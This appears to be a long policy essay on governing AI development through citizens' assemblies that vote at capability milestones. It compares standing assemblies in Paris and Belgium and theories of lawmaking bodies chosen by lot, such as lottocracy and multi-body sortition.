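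The second gap probably has a practical cause. Contracts, arbitration and reputation already exist, so a designer can use them without waiting for a new law. Power over an unwilling company would require one, and lawmakers would have to hand an enormously important decision to people nobody elected.

Some proposals also promise companies something in return. AIRA's designers claim that rules made by a global public would increase the use of AI. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who works at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, wants government and industry to use AI tools to consult the public on a large scale, and he expects this to ease anxiety and boost adoption. His aim is close to "buy-in" in the sense of winning people over. It is fine for a consultation to make people more comfortable with AI, but if the organisers judge it by adoption, they will count a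 refusal as a failure. A body that gives permission has to be able to refuse and still have done its job.

Other groups are campaigning for public deliberation on AI without proposing a specific body to make decisions. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argued for a permanent global assembly and noted that one was being set up, with climate as its first subject. Connected by Data, a British organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data, helped produce a 2024 paper on options for global deliberation, ranging from an independent global assembly to adding AI to the agenda of deliberations already planned. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 the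 campaign sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. If the campaign succeeds, citizens would have a regular voice in talks between governments, but the governments would still decide.

The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades how far an organisation has handed its decisions over to a democratic process. At the low end the process only informs the people in charge, and at the high end it makes the decisions and controls which questions come up. Frazier's Council would rate well on making decisions but badly on controlling the questions, because CAISI decides when to recall it and companies write most of the documents it chooses from. A milestone body would have the same weakness if a company or ministry could decide when a milestone had been reached.

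### What governments and companies have tried

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. Sixty residents drawn by lot met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European policy. EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, so the panel could advise on how to apply the law but not change it.

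Taiwan's assembly, held the same year, had a narrower subject and better timing. Scammers were using deepfakes in online advertisements, and the government did not want to censor the internet. According to Tang, then the digital minister, it texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. From the respondents it selected 447 people who statistically matched the population, and they deliberated online at tables of ten. AI systems facilitated, and an idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine people at the table. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. Tang has credited the assembly with shaping the law, though a government facing a wave of scams might have passed something similar anyway. Still, unlike Belgium's panel, the members had a specific question and a minister who wanted the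 answer.

Companies have reached more people, with less visible effect. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two more Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants and covered questions about generative AI, such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are and how long companies should keep data. Landemore considers the forums proof that large-scale deliberation works, but describes them as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. She also advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build ways of collecting public views. She thinks the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

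Anthropic has the best evidence that public input can improve a model, and its example also shows how easily a company can drop the practice. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and from the model itself.

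In all these cases the organiser chose the question and kept the right to decide what to do with the answer. Meta asked participants how its products should behave, not whether a company should build its next system. Opinion polls have asked something close to the second question, but Frazier points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (7 October 2026), the introduction to an interview with Tang, that polls give only a rough idea of how people would judge particular proposals. So there is no direct evidence of what an informed group of citizens would say if its answer were binding.

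### Which decisions suit an assembly?

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 blog post by Xiyue, offers a way to judge whether a milestone vote is the right kind of task for an assembly by separating four jobs. Xiyue argues that assemblies can set limits in advance on what officials do in an emergency and can review conduct afterwards. They are also very good at working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept. But they should not diagnose technical incidents, because this needs speed and specialised knowledge and the details might be dangerous to share.

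A milestone decision includes parts of all four. Testers should decide whether a system has reached the defined level, because that is a technical finding. The members are well suited to reviewing whether the company's conduct met the conditions attached to its last permission, and to judging whether the benefits of the next stage justify the risk.

The time pressure on members depends mostly on the default rule. If development stops at a milestone, they can take three weekends to decide while the company waits. If it continues until they vote, the company gets further with each week of deliberation, and the vote starts to resemble the emergencies that Xiyue would leave to officials. In this respect, a default of stopping makes the task more suitable for citizens, whether or not it makes AI safer.

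The hardest task to assign is estimating the risk of the next stage. In the earlier two-stage example, stage B gained 30 if it went well and lost 200 if it didn't, so its expected value is positive only if the chance of disaster is below about 13%. Suppose one expert puts that chance at 5% and another at 40%. Stage B's expected value is 18.5 on the first estimate and −62 on the second. Members who agreed about values would still vote differently depending on which expert they believed.

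Xiyue's division would give that question to specialists, but specialists disagree about it. If officials settled on a single estimate before the members met, the officials would in effect have made the decision themselves. If the members chose between the experts, they would be doing something close to the technical diagnosis that Xiyue thinks assemblies do badly. The members could instead see the whole range of estimates and decide how much disagreement they would tolerate before letting development go on. That is a question about acceptable risk, so it suits an assembly. This approach would also tend to produce refusals whenever experts were far apart, as they are now.

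The details of the tests could be dangerous too. If a system reached a milestone by finding new ways to break into computer networks, the evidence might work as instructions for an attack. Members could see a summary, or a few could get security clearance and report to the rest. Either way, most members would have to rely on someone else's description of what the system had done.

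## How do the standing assemblies in Paris and Belgium work?

The citizens' groups that governments and companies have consulted about AI all dissolved once they had answered. Paris and Belgium have four institutions that continue as their members change: the Paris Citizens' Assembly, the Citizens' Council of German-speaking Belgium, the Brussels climate assembly, and the committees of the Brussels parliament in which citizens sit beside elected members. They deal mostly with local matters, from reading in schools to phone masts, and none can stop anything by its own vote. But their founders had to decide who picks the topics, how members join and leave, and who checks whether the government kept its promises, and the founders of a body voting on AI milestones would have to do the same.

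### Paris: three cohorts and two bills

The Paris council created the Assembly and adopted its rules in a single 2021 resolution, according to Ville de Paris' *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (2025). The Assembly's 100 members all leave together at the end of a term. The first three cohorts produced five resolutions, which are requests for the city to act, and two bills, which become city law if the council passes them.

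| Cohort | Term | Subjects | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 to March 2023 | Children's reading, energy renovation of homes, a street code | Three resolutions |
| Second | July 2023 to June 2024 | Garden streets, homelessness | One resolution, one bill |
| Third | September 2024 to mid-2025 | Loneliness, citizens' powers | One resolution, one bill |

For the first cohort, Paris drew names from the electoral register, which holds about a million people, and adjusted the result for age, sex and education. It held a separate lottery for residents aged 16 to 18 who had a city citizenship card. Most foreigners could not be selected, because only French and other EU citizens can register to vote in municipal elections. In a leaflet, Ville de Paris (2023) invited residents from outside the EU to put their names forward for the second cohort.

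By the third cohort, the city had reserved a fixed 15 seats for citizens of non-EU countries and 5 for the young cardholders, according to Ville de Paris' *L’Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions*. To fill the other 80, officials drew 10,000 names from the electoral register, then held a second draw that balanced sex, age, district and education.

The city draws voters' names automatically, but residents from outside the EU had to come across the call and fill in a form to enter the lottery. The 15 members chosen this way had therefore already shown interest, though so have many of the voters who accept a place. French residents who never registered to vote can't be drawn. A national body for AI would be more representative if it drew names from a population register or an address list, where the country has one.

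Members don't need any particular skills. They attend ten to fifteen sessions over a term, mostly on weekday evenings and some Saturdays, and the city pays them 49.60 euros per half-day, in line with the rate for jurors. Fifteen half-days would bring in 744 euros, a modest sum for somebody who has to find childcare or give up a shift. In 20 Minutes' *Paris : « Pour une première expérience, nous n'avons pas à rougir »* (2023), members said so many people had left the first cohort that the city let all 50 substitutes sit as full members, to keep at least 50 people attending. One member, a transport engineer, attributed the departures to the time the work takes out of daily life.

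Terms have since shortened from about sixteen months to about ten, which probably makes it easier to keep members but leaves them less time to learn. The terms are not staggered, so each cohort starts without experienced members. City staff, who plan and lead the sessions, are the main source of continuity. For three years after their term ends, former members may also attend a monthly meeting where residents question elected officials before the council sits.

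#### Who sets the agenda

The mayor's team and the members share control of the agenda. The second cohort chose to work on garden streets, which have enough planting and open soil to feel like a garden, and the mayor's team assigned it the topic of homelessness. The plan for the third cohort also included one workshop on a subject from the mayor's team and another on a subject the members considered most pressing.

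Most of the members' information comes through the city too. For its bill on citizens' powers, the third cohort held 44 hearings, with sixteen officials from the city's own departments, eleven people from associations or other participatory bodies, seven academics, six representatives of other public administrations and four politicians from different parties. City officials made up more than a third. This could tilt the result even if everyone acted in good faith, because officials know best what their departments already do and what they consider impractical. If an AI company supplied a third of the witnesses for a milestone vote, the members would likewise hear many arguments that stopping was impractical.

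Members of the first cohort who spoke to 20 Minutes did not complain of being steered. They said they had met everyone they asked to meet, and they praised the discreet official who helped them with drafting. In 20 Minutes' *Paris : Rénovation énergétique, « code de la rue », Plan lecture…* (2023), Catherine Dumas, a councillor from the right-wing opposition party Les Républicains, called the Assembly a publicity exercise that had nothing to do with democracy, though she did not blame the people drawn by lot.

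#### What the Assembly can do

Since October 2023, the council's rules have let the Assembly put one bill a year to a vote, through the deputy mayor in charge of citizen participation. The city calls such a bill "a law for the city of Paris", but it formally belongs to the mayor's team. The third cohort's bill, Ville de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), has a heading that describes it as the executive's, presented in the Assembly's name. The resolution on loneliness, Ville de Paris' *Vœu relatif à la lutte contre la solitude* (2025), has the same label. The Assembly therefore depends on the mayor's right to propose bills, and a mayor who disliked a bill might decline to introduce it.

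The council adopted the first cohort's three resolutions unanimously, then passed both of the second cohort's texts and the third cohort's bill. This may mean that the proposals were good, or that members and officials had settled any conflict during drafting. Because the assembly has never lost a vote, it is also unclear what happens when elected politicians disagree with it, as they would if it refused to let AI development continue.

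The homelessness bill was the first the Assembly wrote. Its members started with 43 ideas and cut them to 20 measures covering young people leaving care, emergency shelter, social workers' pay and tools, and access to housing. The council passed the bill in July 2024, along with the resolution on garden streets. A year later the city published a progress report on both, Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025). It shows that some of the city's responses are much smaller than the Assembly's requests.

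| What the members asked for | What the city reported a year later |
|---|---|
| Plans for at least 3,000 new shelter places | Several temporary sites, including two about to open for 80 people in families and about 50 young people |
| A study following young people in care from age 17 to 25 | A quick in-house study of recent care leavers, due that autumn |
| A committee in every district to follow each homeless person's case | In place since September 2024, with 65 meetings that year and plans for more than 200 cases |
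| An assessment of whether to create a new kind of financial aid | A payment of up to 500 euros for essentials |
| 100 garden streets before the 2026 elections | Seven streets and squares named as examples, and others planned |

The committees exist because the members asked for them, or at least soon after they asked. The link to the members' requests is weaker for other measures the city listed. It had been testing help with benefit claims since 2022, and its reform of reception centres dates from April 2024, three months before the council voted. Both measures are real, but the city was doing them anyway. Similarly, the city had already planned to adopt a street code in the summer of 2023, so the members influenced the contents of the July 2023 code, the first cohort's best-known result, more than the decision to adopt one.

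#### The right of follow-up

Paris calls these reports the "right of follow-up". Former members attend meetings where officials go through each recommendation, and they can raise an alert if something has stalled. The first cohort met this way in April 2024 and again in July 2025, which was more than two years after its term ended.

The matching report on that cohort, also called *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (Ville de Paris, 2025), covers measures the city had not fully carried out as well as its successes. Members had asked for a fresh look at speech therapists working in schools, and the city said the scheme was on hold until it could recruit one. They had wanted a quality label for managing agents who were good at energy renovation, and the city offered to study how it might promote an existing certificate. They had also asked for a compulsory vote on renovation at meetings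 of flat owners, but this would have needed a change in national rules, so the city could only lobby the state and work with the managing agents.

The last example is the most relevant to AI. Paris residents can put a demand to the Paris council, but the council doesn't control national property law. A citizens' body in one country would face the same problem with a company that trains its models in another.

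The city writes these reports about itself, so readers have to take its descriptions largely on trust. Publishing them still helps, because anyone can compare 3,000 shelter places with 130. If a milestone body attached conditions to its approval, it would need the same line-by-line record, preferably written by someone other than the company.

In March 2025, eight months after the council adopted the resolution for 100 garden streets, the city asked all voters whether it should plant and pedestrianise 500 more. Of those who voted, 66% said yes, but only about 4% of the electorate took part. The few dozen Assembly members chosen by lot had worked for a year to produce a detailed definition of a garden street, which required at least half of its surface to be open soil. The referendum drew tens of thousands of voters but involved no discussion of open soil. The city treated the result as a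 mandate for a bigger programme. The Assembly's members had picked garden streets as a subject themselves, but the city wrote the referendum question.

#### What members wanted when asked about their own powers

The third cohort had the chance to redesign the system. It had four possible subjects and chose to work on how Parisians could have a continuous say in city decisions, which it called "the mandate of all mandates". Forty-eight of the 100 members joined the workshops. They presented 20 measures in mid-2025, and the council adopted them that July.

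They wanted to fill the city's youth council and its council of European residents by lottery, because other schemes attracted "always the same people". They also wanted pay for everyone who served on a body chosen by lot, and the right of follow-up for every participatory scheme. Residents from outside the EU could vote in city referendums, and citizens could suggest the questions. The mayor's team would still pick the question but would have to publish its reasons.

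None of the 20 measures would have made the Assembly's own decisions binding. The members said they had deliberately tried to improve what existed before inventing anything new, and French law would also have stopped them from taking the final vote away from elected councillors. They separately sent 16 demands to the national government, which can change such laws. Still, after nine months considering who should decide, the members left the decision with elected politicians. Designers of a binding body for AI should not assume that its members would want that authority.

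The members also asked for assemblies in the city's districts. A draft from October 2025 set minimum standards for any district that wanted an assembly. Each would have at least 22 members, at least 70% of them drawn by lot, and terms of 10 to 18 months. Districts could replace all the members at once, as the city had done with its own assembly through three cohorts, or stagger terms by replacing a half or a third at a time.

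#### After the 2026 elections

In March 2026 Paris elected a new council, which chose Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor by 103 votes out of 163, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire, a Socialist, had been first deputy to Anne Hidalgo, the mayor who launched the Assembly, so the Assembly has never had to work with a council majority critical of it.

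The Paris Assembly lost a legal protection, at least briefly, when a new council was elected. Its right to present a bill was in the old council's rules of procedure, and French law requires a newly elected council to adopt its own rules within six months. A majority therefore has to write that right in again after every municipal election. The 2021 resolution that created the Assembly doesn't expire this way, so the Assembly could continue to exist under resolutions alone, without the right to present a bill.

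The council adopted its new rules in July 2026. At the same sitting, it rejected, by 98 votes to 8, a proposal to count online petitions towards the citizens' right of initiative (Conseil de Paris, *Compte rendu sommaire*, 2026). The vote suggests that the council has little interest in giving residents more ways to participate.

At the same sitting, councillors debated what to do with the advice of a separate citizens' convention on the protection of children. A left-wing group proposed a resolution on carrying out "the" recommendations, which lost by 82 votes to 32. The mayor's team then passed its own version, whose title refers only to carrying out "recommendations". The difference is one small French word, and the two texts may have been closer than the vote implies, but a government that can write its own version of the citizens' advice doesn't need to reject it.

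The new administration also had to review the third cohort's measures and decide whether to fund them. The city had promised a first review by summer 2026. The council's vote had committed it to the measures but not to any spending, all of which the bill made "subject to a funding decision".

### Ostbelgien: one group picks the questions and others answer them

The German-speaking Community of Belgium (Ostbelgien) has roughly 80,000 residents and a 25-member parliament that makes laws on matters including schools, social care and housing. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously for a decree that made citizens' assemblies a permanent part of its work. In Paris, one group both sets the agenda and writes the recommendations, while Ostbelgien gives these tasks to separate groups.

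The permanent part is the Citizens' Council, whose 24 members serve for 18 months. Every six months, a lottery picks replacements for eight of them. Only people who have already sat in one of the region's citizens' assemblies can enter that lottery. There were no former assembly members at the start, so the first Council combined people drawn by lot, participants from an earlier trial on childcare, and nominees of the political parties.

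The Council chooses a topic, convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 residents to discuss it, and decides the assembly's exact size and length. A separate lottery selects the members from all residents aged 16 or over, regardless of nationality. The Council itself, the government, groups in parliament, and any resident who collects 100 signatures can suggest topics. The assembly hears evidence, writes its recommendations and dissolves, and the Council then tracks what politicians do with them. Early assemblies dealt with the care of older people, inclusive schooling and affordable housing.

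The follow-up to the assembly's recommendations is the strongest part of the design. The decree obliges parliament to discuss them in public with the assembly's members and the responsible minister. Parliament and the minister must state whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons if they won't. They can refuse them all, but they must later meet the members again and account for what has happened.

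The community's small size probably helps. It has one member of parliament for about every 3,200 residents, so a politician who dismisses an assembly may well meet one of its members in a shop. In a country of 60 million, the same duty to give reasons would put much less social pressure on a minister, and a company deciding whether to respect a refusal would feel even less.

Ostbelgien's two-layer model could address a problem with the milestone body. In the imagined cycle, the same 150 members watch for milestones, hear the evidence and vote, and they may grow close to AI companies and testers over eighteen months of regular contact. Under the Ostbelgien model, a small, experienced council would keep track of the testing and of the conditions set last time, and a new assembly would decide each milestone after a few weekends of evidence. Lobbyists would have far less time to find and influence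 the people with the votes.

The drawbacks of the Ostbelgien model are that each assembly has to learn the subject from the beginning, and that the Council gains considerable power by wording the question. "Should development continue?" would lead to a very different discussion from "Under what conditions should development continue?" The Council can also decide whether to ask at all. A milestone system would have to remove that discretion, because a predefined trigger is meant to keep anyone from postponing the review.

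The decree is ordinary legislation, so the parliament that passed it can change it and has since amended it. But any change requires an open vote, and a majority that wanted to abolish the system would have to defend doing so. The other bodies can gradually disappear without anyone voting to end them.

### The Brussels climate assembly

The Brussels regional government, and in particular Alain Maron, its Green environment minister, launched a climate assembly in early 2023 for the region's roughly 1.2 million residents. The assembly works in cycles, each with a new topic and 100 new members drawn by lot. The first cycle covered housing and green space in the city and produced 80 recommendations. The second covered food.

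At the end of each cycle, ten of the 100 members stay on as a follow-up committee to check how the government responds, which gives the assembly some continuity. The government promised a first reaction within a few months and a fuller account after about a year. The members of one cycle also help choose the topic of the next, so control over the agenda moves from ministers to citizens once the system is running.

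Eighty recommendations are a lot for ten people to follow. If each needed one hour of reading and questioning a quarter, that would take 320 hours a year, or 32 per volunteer. A government can also accept most of such a list without accepting anything it finds difficult, and report a high rate of success. A milestone vote would avoid both problems because there is only one main answer to follow up. Attaching conditions to a yes would bring them back, which is a reason to attach few.

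The Brussels climate assembly is permanent mainly in the sense that the government intended to keep convening it. Each cycle needs organisers, venues, facilitators and payments to members, so ministers must be willing to commission it. After the regional elections of June 2024, the Brussels parties failed for more than a year to form a new government. Outgoing ministers stayed on with limited powers, which made new commitments harder, and the Greens had lost badly at the polls. No law required a third cycle, so it depended on political sponsors who had been weakened, in a region that was short of money.

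The timing would be awkward for AI, because capabilities would keep advancing during coalition talks and a system could pass a milestone when no minister had the authority to convene the members.

### Committees of citizens and members of parliament

In December 2019, the Brussels regional parliament changed its rules to allow "deliberative committees" of 45 residents and 15 members of parliament. The French-speaking parliament of Brussels adopted the same system, with smaller committees when it meets alone. Parliament selects the residents by the usual two-round lottery. Groups in parliament can propose topics, as can residents aged 16 or over who collect 1,000 signatures, but parliament decides which to take up.

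The 45 citizens on each committee serve for only one topic, so these committees are not standing bodies in the strict sense. Only the procedure, the staff who run it and the elected members are permanent, and some of those members may sit on more than one committee.

Citizens and politicians hear the same witnesses and draft the recommendations together, but they vote separately. The citizens vote in secret, and their vote is advisory because Belgium's constitution reserves lawmaking for elected representatives. The politicians vote in public, and any who vote against the citizens' majority must explain why. Parliament reports back to the participants within about six months on what it has done.

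The first committee met in spring 2021 and considered 5G, then a new generation of mobile networks. This was the closest any of the four bodies has come to deciding about a technology. Brussels had some of Europe's strictest limits on radiation from phone masts, and operators said they could not offer 5G unless the limits were loosened. Some residents feared for their health, and others objected to the energy use or doubted that anyone needed faster phones.

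The committee was asked how residents wanted the 5G antennas installed, taking account of health, the environment and the economy. Members could ask for safeguards but could not simply refuse the antennas. They produced about 40 recommendations. The region later relaxed its limits, and operators launched 5G there in 2023. This is the one case in which a Belgian lottery body considered a contested technology, and it provides no evidence on how such a body would use the power to refuse.

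Elected members who have spent several weekends with the citizens understand the recommendations and know how to draft something a ministry can use. They may also feel some responsibility for getting the recommendations through parliament. But 15 politicians who are used to debating can easily lead 45 citizens who aren't, especially on a technical subject, and facilitators have to work hard to prevent it. Party discipline is also a problem. If a governing party had promised investors that AI development would continue, its members could arrive with their minds made up and already practised at defending that position.

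In 2026 the parliament postponed a topic because it lacked the money. Its rules still provided for the committees, and no majority had voted to end them.

### What keeps a standing body alive?

Each of the four has a different combination of legal protection, money and political support.

| Body | Who serves | Who chooses the topic | What politicians owe the members | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
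| Paris Citizens' Assembly | 100 people, all replaced together | Members and the mayor's team | A council vote on one bill a year, and progress reports | A council resolution, rules rewritten after each election, and yearly funding |
| Ostbelgien | A Council of 24, with a third replaced every six months, and a new assembly for each topic | The Council | Public debate, reasons for refusals and a later review | A decree |
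| Brussels climate assembly | 100 new people each cycle, ten of whom stay on to follow up | Government at first, then members | A reaction and a later progress report | The government's commitment |
| Brussels mixed committees | 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament, new for each topic | Parliament, partly on petitions | Public explanation of contrary votes, and a report within months | Parliament's rules, and money when there is some |

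Ostbelgien's system is the most secure, because its decree sets out what parliament must do. Political support has also helped it survive, since the parties voted for it unanimously and none has had much to gain from attacking it. It is unknown how well the decree would protect the system if the system had just harmed politicians' interests.

In Brussels, a topic was delayed when the money ran out, despite written rules. Designs for citizens' bodies should pay more attention to budgets than they usually do, because it is easier to quietly cut a budget than to repeal a law. A milestone body could receive a flat sum that rises with inflation. This would be safer than a fixed share of a levy on AI companies, which would spare the body annual budget negotiations but make its income grow with the industry it was supposed to restrain.

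Political support protected the Assembly in Paris, where the mayor's former deputy won the election. Such support is weak protection for a body meant to refuse approval. Paris politicians have passed the members' texts with little apparent difficulty, and the city could present ideas for more trees and better help for homeless people as its own. A government would stop supporting an assembly if one of its votes drove away the country's leading AI company.

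An AI body might be harder to neglect than any of these four. If the Paris Assembly didn't meet next year, the council would carry on making decisions, and most residents wouldn't notice. The same is true in Ostbelgien and Brussels, so politicians can neglect these bodies with almost no consequences. Under a default rule that stopped AI development at each milestone, no company could go further until the members had met. The companies themselves would therefore lobby for the body to have staff, money and a full set of members.

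They would also lobby to change the default, and opponents of AI would have a reason to deny the body the resources it needs to meet, since it couldn't approve anything without meeting. The law would need to address both problems, for example by letting a court order the lottery to go ahead if ministers failed to hold it. None of the four bodies has needed such a rule, because nobody has yet had a strong reason to stop one from meeting.

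## What do plans for lawmaking bodies chosen by lot add?

The standing bodies in Paris and Belgium advise politicians or submit bills to them, so their founders never had to decide how far to trust ordinary people with the final say. A few political theorists have faced that question, because they want people drawn by lot to make the law. They did not have AI milestones in mind, so what each plan would mean for a milestone vote has to be inferred.

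### Guerrero's single-issue legislatures

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, would replace elections with what he calls lottocracy, a system in which bodies chosen by lot make the law. His argument in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021) starts from voters' ignorance. Modern policy is complicated, and one vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to study policy. When nobody watches politicians closely, they become easy targets for anyone with the money to influence them.

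The 2024 book *Lottocracy: Democracy Without Elections* proposes twenty national legislatures for the US, each covering one policy area, such as health care or trade. Each would have 450 members serving three-year terms, and a lottery would replace 150 of them every year. A critical review of the book in Boston Review, also titled *Lottocracy*, explains how they would make a law. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups propose policies, and the 300 members in their second or third year choose which to take up. In the learning phase, members hear from experts, who might be drawn at random from a database, and from advocates, who might have to show public support through signatures or endorsements. An assembly of experienced members oversees the choice of speakers. Members of the public who can spare a week may follow day-long discussions of the final five proposals, and a poll of them helps guide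 the legislature. The members then deliberate and vote.

Service would be voluntary, and Guerrero suggests paying members at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they earn more than that. His earlier plan, described in Rutgers' *Are Politics Broken?*, had 30 legislatures of 300 people. His newer plan keeps the total of 9,000 lawmakers but puts them in fewer, larger chambers.

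An AI legislature on this model would write the rules for developers as well as vote at milestones. At least 300 of its members would always have a year's experience, and many would still be there to see whether the forecasts they heard at one milestone had come true by the next. The drawback is that it would deal only with AI. Guerrero lists concerns that separate legislatures might make policies that don't fit together, have trouble sharing a budget, and lose the chance to bargain across policy areas, though he thinks careful design could address them. A vote to halt the training of more capable AI would affect the army, the electricity grid and medical research, which other chambers would oversee. Members who heard about nothing but AI for three years might also overrate its dangers or become protective of the industry.

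### Bouricius's separate bodies

In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, Terrill Bouricius (2013), a former Vermont legislator, says it is a mistake to give every stage of lawmaking to one chamber. He bases his alternative on ancient Athens, while acknowledging that the city kept slaves and excluded women from citizenship. A council of 500, chosen by lot, prepared the business of the People's Assembly. After a reform in 402 BC, the Assembly could no longer pass laws. It could only call for a panel of 1,001 citizens over 30, chosen by lot for that one task, to decide on them. Courts of 501 or more, also chosen by lot, could overrule the Assembly. Bouricius quotes the historian Mogens Herman Hansen, who thought that considering a proposal twice improved decisions and gave people time to recover from the influence of a skilled speaker.

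In the modern version, an Agenda Council decides which subjects need a law but does not write any. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* says its members are drawn by lot from people who are interested and serve paid three-year terms. Panels of volunteers draft proposals, and a review panel drawn by lot turns them into a finished bill. A new jury then hears the case for and against and votes in secret, usually within days. Enthusiastic people are useful for drafting, but the final vote is better left to people with no attachment to the text. Bouricius says a government could use the scheme for one law or one area of policy without changing the rest of its constitution.

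Applied to AI, this would work much like the Ostbelgien model, where a long-serving group would prepare each milestone decision and a fresh jury would make it. Bouricius would also separate drafting from voting, so that the people who wrote the conditions for an approval could not vote on them. The law could set the question, for example "May developers train systems beyond this level until the next milestone?", so that the long-serving group would only organise the evidence and draft conditions.

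A fresh jury needs to be large, because a small one is more likely to differ from the public by chance. Suppose that 55% of the public would approve the next stage if they heard all the evidence, and that approval requires 60% of the jury. The jury should then refuse, but the lottery could still pick enough supporters to approve.

| Size of jury | Votes needed | Chance of approving by luck |
|---|---|---|
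| 150 | 90 | About 1 in 8 |
| 400 | 240 | About 1 in 40 |
| 1,001 | 601 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

If a company could repeat the same request before a new jury of 150 each time, it would have roughly even odds of getting approval at least once in five attempts. A chamber with the same members would probably give the same answer each time. So a design with new juries would need larger ones than most assemblies use, or a rule against repeating a request until something had changed.

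### Open democracy and the European Citizens' Assembly

Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) has less institutional detail than Guerrero's book. She would put an assembly drawn by lot at the centre of lawmaking and give everybody else ways to reach it. newDemocracy's *Politics Without Politicians* (2020), an article about her ideas, describes rule by lottery combined with crowdsourced feedback. Citizens could also petition to put a subject on the agenda or to force a referendum on a law. According to Internazionale, her later book, also called *Politics Without Politicians*, argues for a system run entirely by rotating groups of citizens. Most of the assembly promoters its reporter interviewed did not want to go that far, and thought it right that elected politicians usually have the last word.

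The open channel is the useful part of Landemore's theory for a milestone body, because a capability milestone covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. A petition through it could bring the members together early if an engineer knew that a company had hidden a bad result, or if a system that had not reached any milestone was harming people.

*The European Citizens' Assembly* (Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2023) applies similar ideas to the European Union. Claudia Chwalisz also helped design the permanent bodies in Paris and Ostbelgien. The proposed assembly would have several hundred members, whom organisers might draw from a pool of 50,000 people selected by lot each year. A third would leave every four months, so each person would serve for a year. The assembly would set its own agenda, but EU institutions or a successful citizens' petition could also start a debate. Smaller panels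 would do most of the work, and some would monitor important decisions by EU agencies, over which voters have little control. In a similar body for AI, a capability milestone could also trigger a debate, and a panel could monitor the office that certified the milestone.

Kalypso Nicolaidis, one of the four co-authors, argues for a slightly different version in *Representing European citizens*, a forum on the idea. Her assembly would have 300 members, with a third replaced every six months. She points out that people who accept an invitation to a European assembly probably care more about Europe than those who decline, which would tilt the assembly towards closer integration. Some scholars would therefore balance the members by attitude to Europe as well as by age or education. Organisers of an AI body could balance its members in a similar way by asking everyone who accepted, before the second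 draw, whether they wanted AI development to speed up or slow down.

Neither version could make binding decisions alone, because no EU institution can. Berg and colleagues want the assembly to be more than advisory, and suggest that the European Parliament could adopt its resolutions or reject them with reasons. Nicolaidis thinks lawmaking should stay tied to the electorate's consent, and prefers to let the assembly write questions for referendums. For AI, that would mean a few hundred people studying the evidence and the whole electorate voting at each milestone. Everyone would keep an equal vote, but most people would vote without having heard the evidence, and many might not vote at all, as in the Paris referendum on garden streets.

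### Members whom nobody can vote out

In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020), the New York University political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick object that random selection removes a reason for lawmakers to behave well. They argue that elections work because a legislator's vote matters enough to be worth thinking about and voters can remove a legislator who uses it badly. A member chosen by lot also has a powerful vote, but will leave office on the same day however he uses it. A trade group need not bribe such members, because if it becomes known for giving former members well-paid jobs, current members can work out how to earn one.

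Guerrero replies that voters don't provide much of a check, because they can't tell whether politicians are solving problems. In *Lottocracy*, a review of his book, Amanda Greene (2026) says he also separates political accountability, which is roughly answering to people who can remove you, from moral accountability, which is owing them a justification for what you do. He thinks political accountability has little value by itself, and that a lottery can provide the moral kind just as well. Greene objects that political accountability often encourages the moral kind. Landemore replies that representatives can account for themselves by explaining their decisions in public, and that citizens can challenge those decisions through petitions and referendums. Nicolaidis adds that an assembly can answer for its decisions collectively even if its members cannot do so individually.

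Landa and Pevnick answer the point about ignorance by arguing that voters don't need to understand policies if they can notice results. A government that ruins the economy tends to lose office, even if few people can explain what it did wrong. This works best when the results arrive before the next election. With AI, people may enjoy better software within months, while the worst harms could come years later, or so suddenly that changing the government would no longer help. Elections would therefore be a weaker check on decisions about AI than on, for example, school funding. Choosing members by lot instead of electing them would lose less accountability as a result, but this doesn't show that they would decide any better.

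Giving the body only one power also helps, because voters could still replace the parliament that set the body's rules, and that parliament could change those rules. Landa and Pevnick accept that citizens defer less to a chamber chosen by lot when elected institutions or courts constrain it. They also predict that lawmakers chosen by lot would vote themselves generous salaries and pensions, which members of a milestone body could not do if parliament set their pay.

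Limiting the body to one power doesn't stop members from selling their influence, because that power is no less valuable. Landa and Pevnick explain why nobody seems to have tried to corrupt earlier citizens' bodies. Deliberative polls, in which a random sample discusses an issue and then answers a survey, decide nothing. The citizens' assembly in British Columbia dealt with an unusual subject that had no obvious winners and losers. A vote on an AI milestone would be binding, and everybody would know beforehand who stood to gain from approval. The imagined August vote fell seven short of approval. If seven more members had voted yes because they expected million-dollar jobs, the company would have spent seven million dollars on a decision that might be worth billions.

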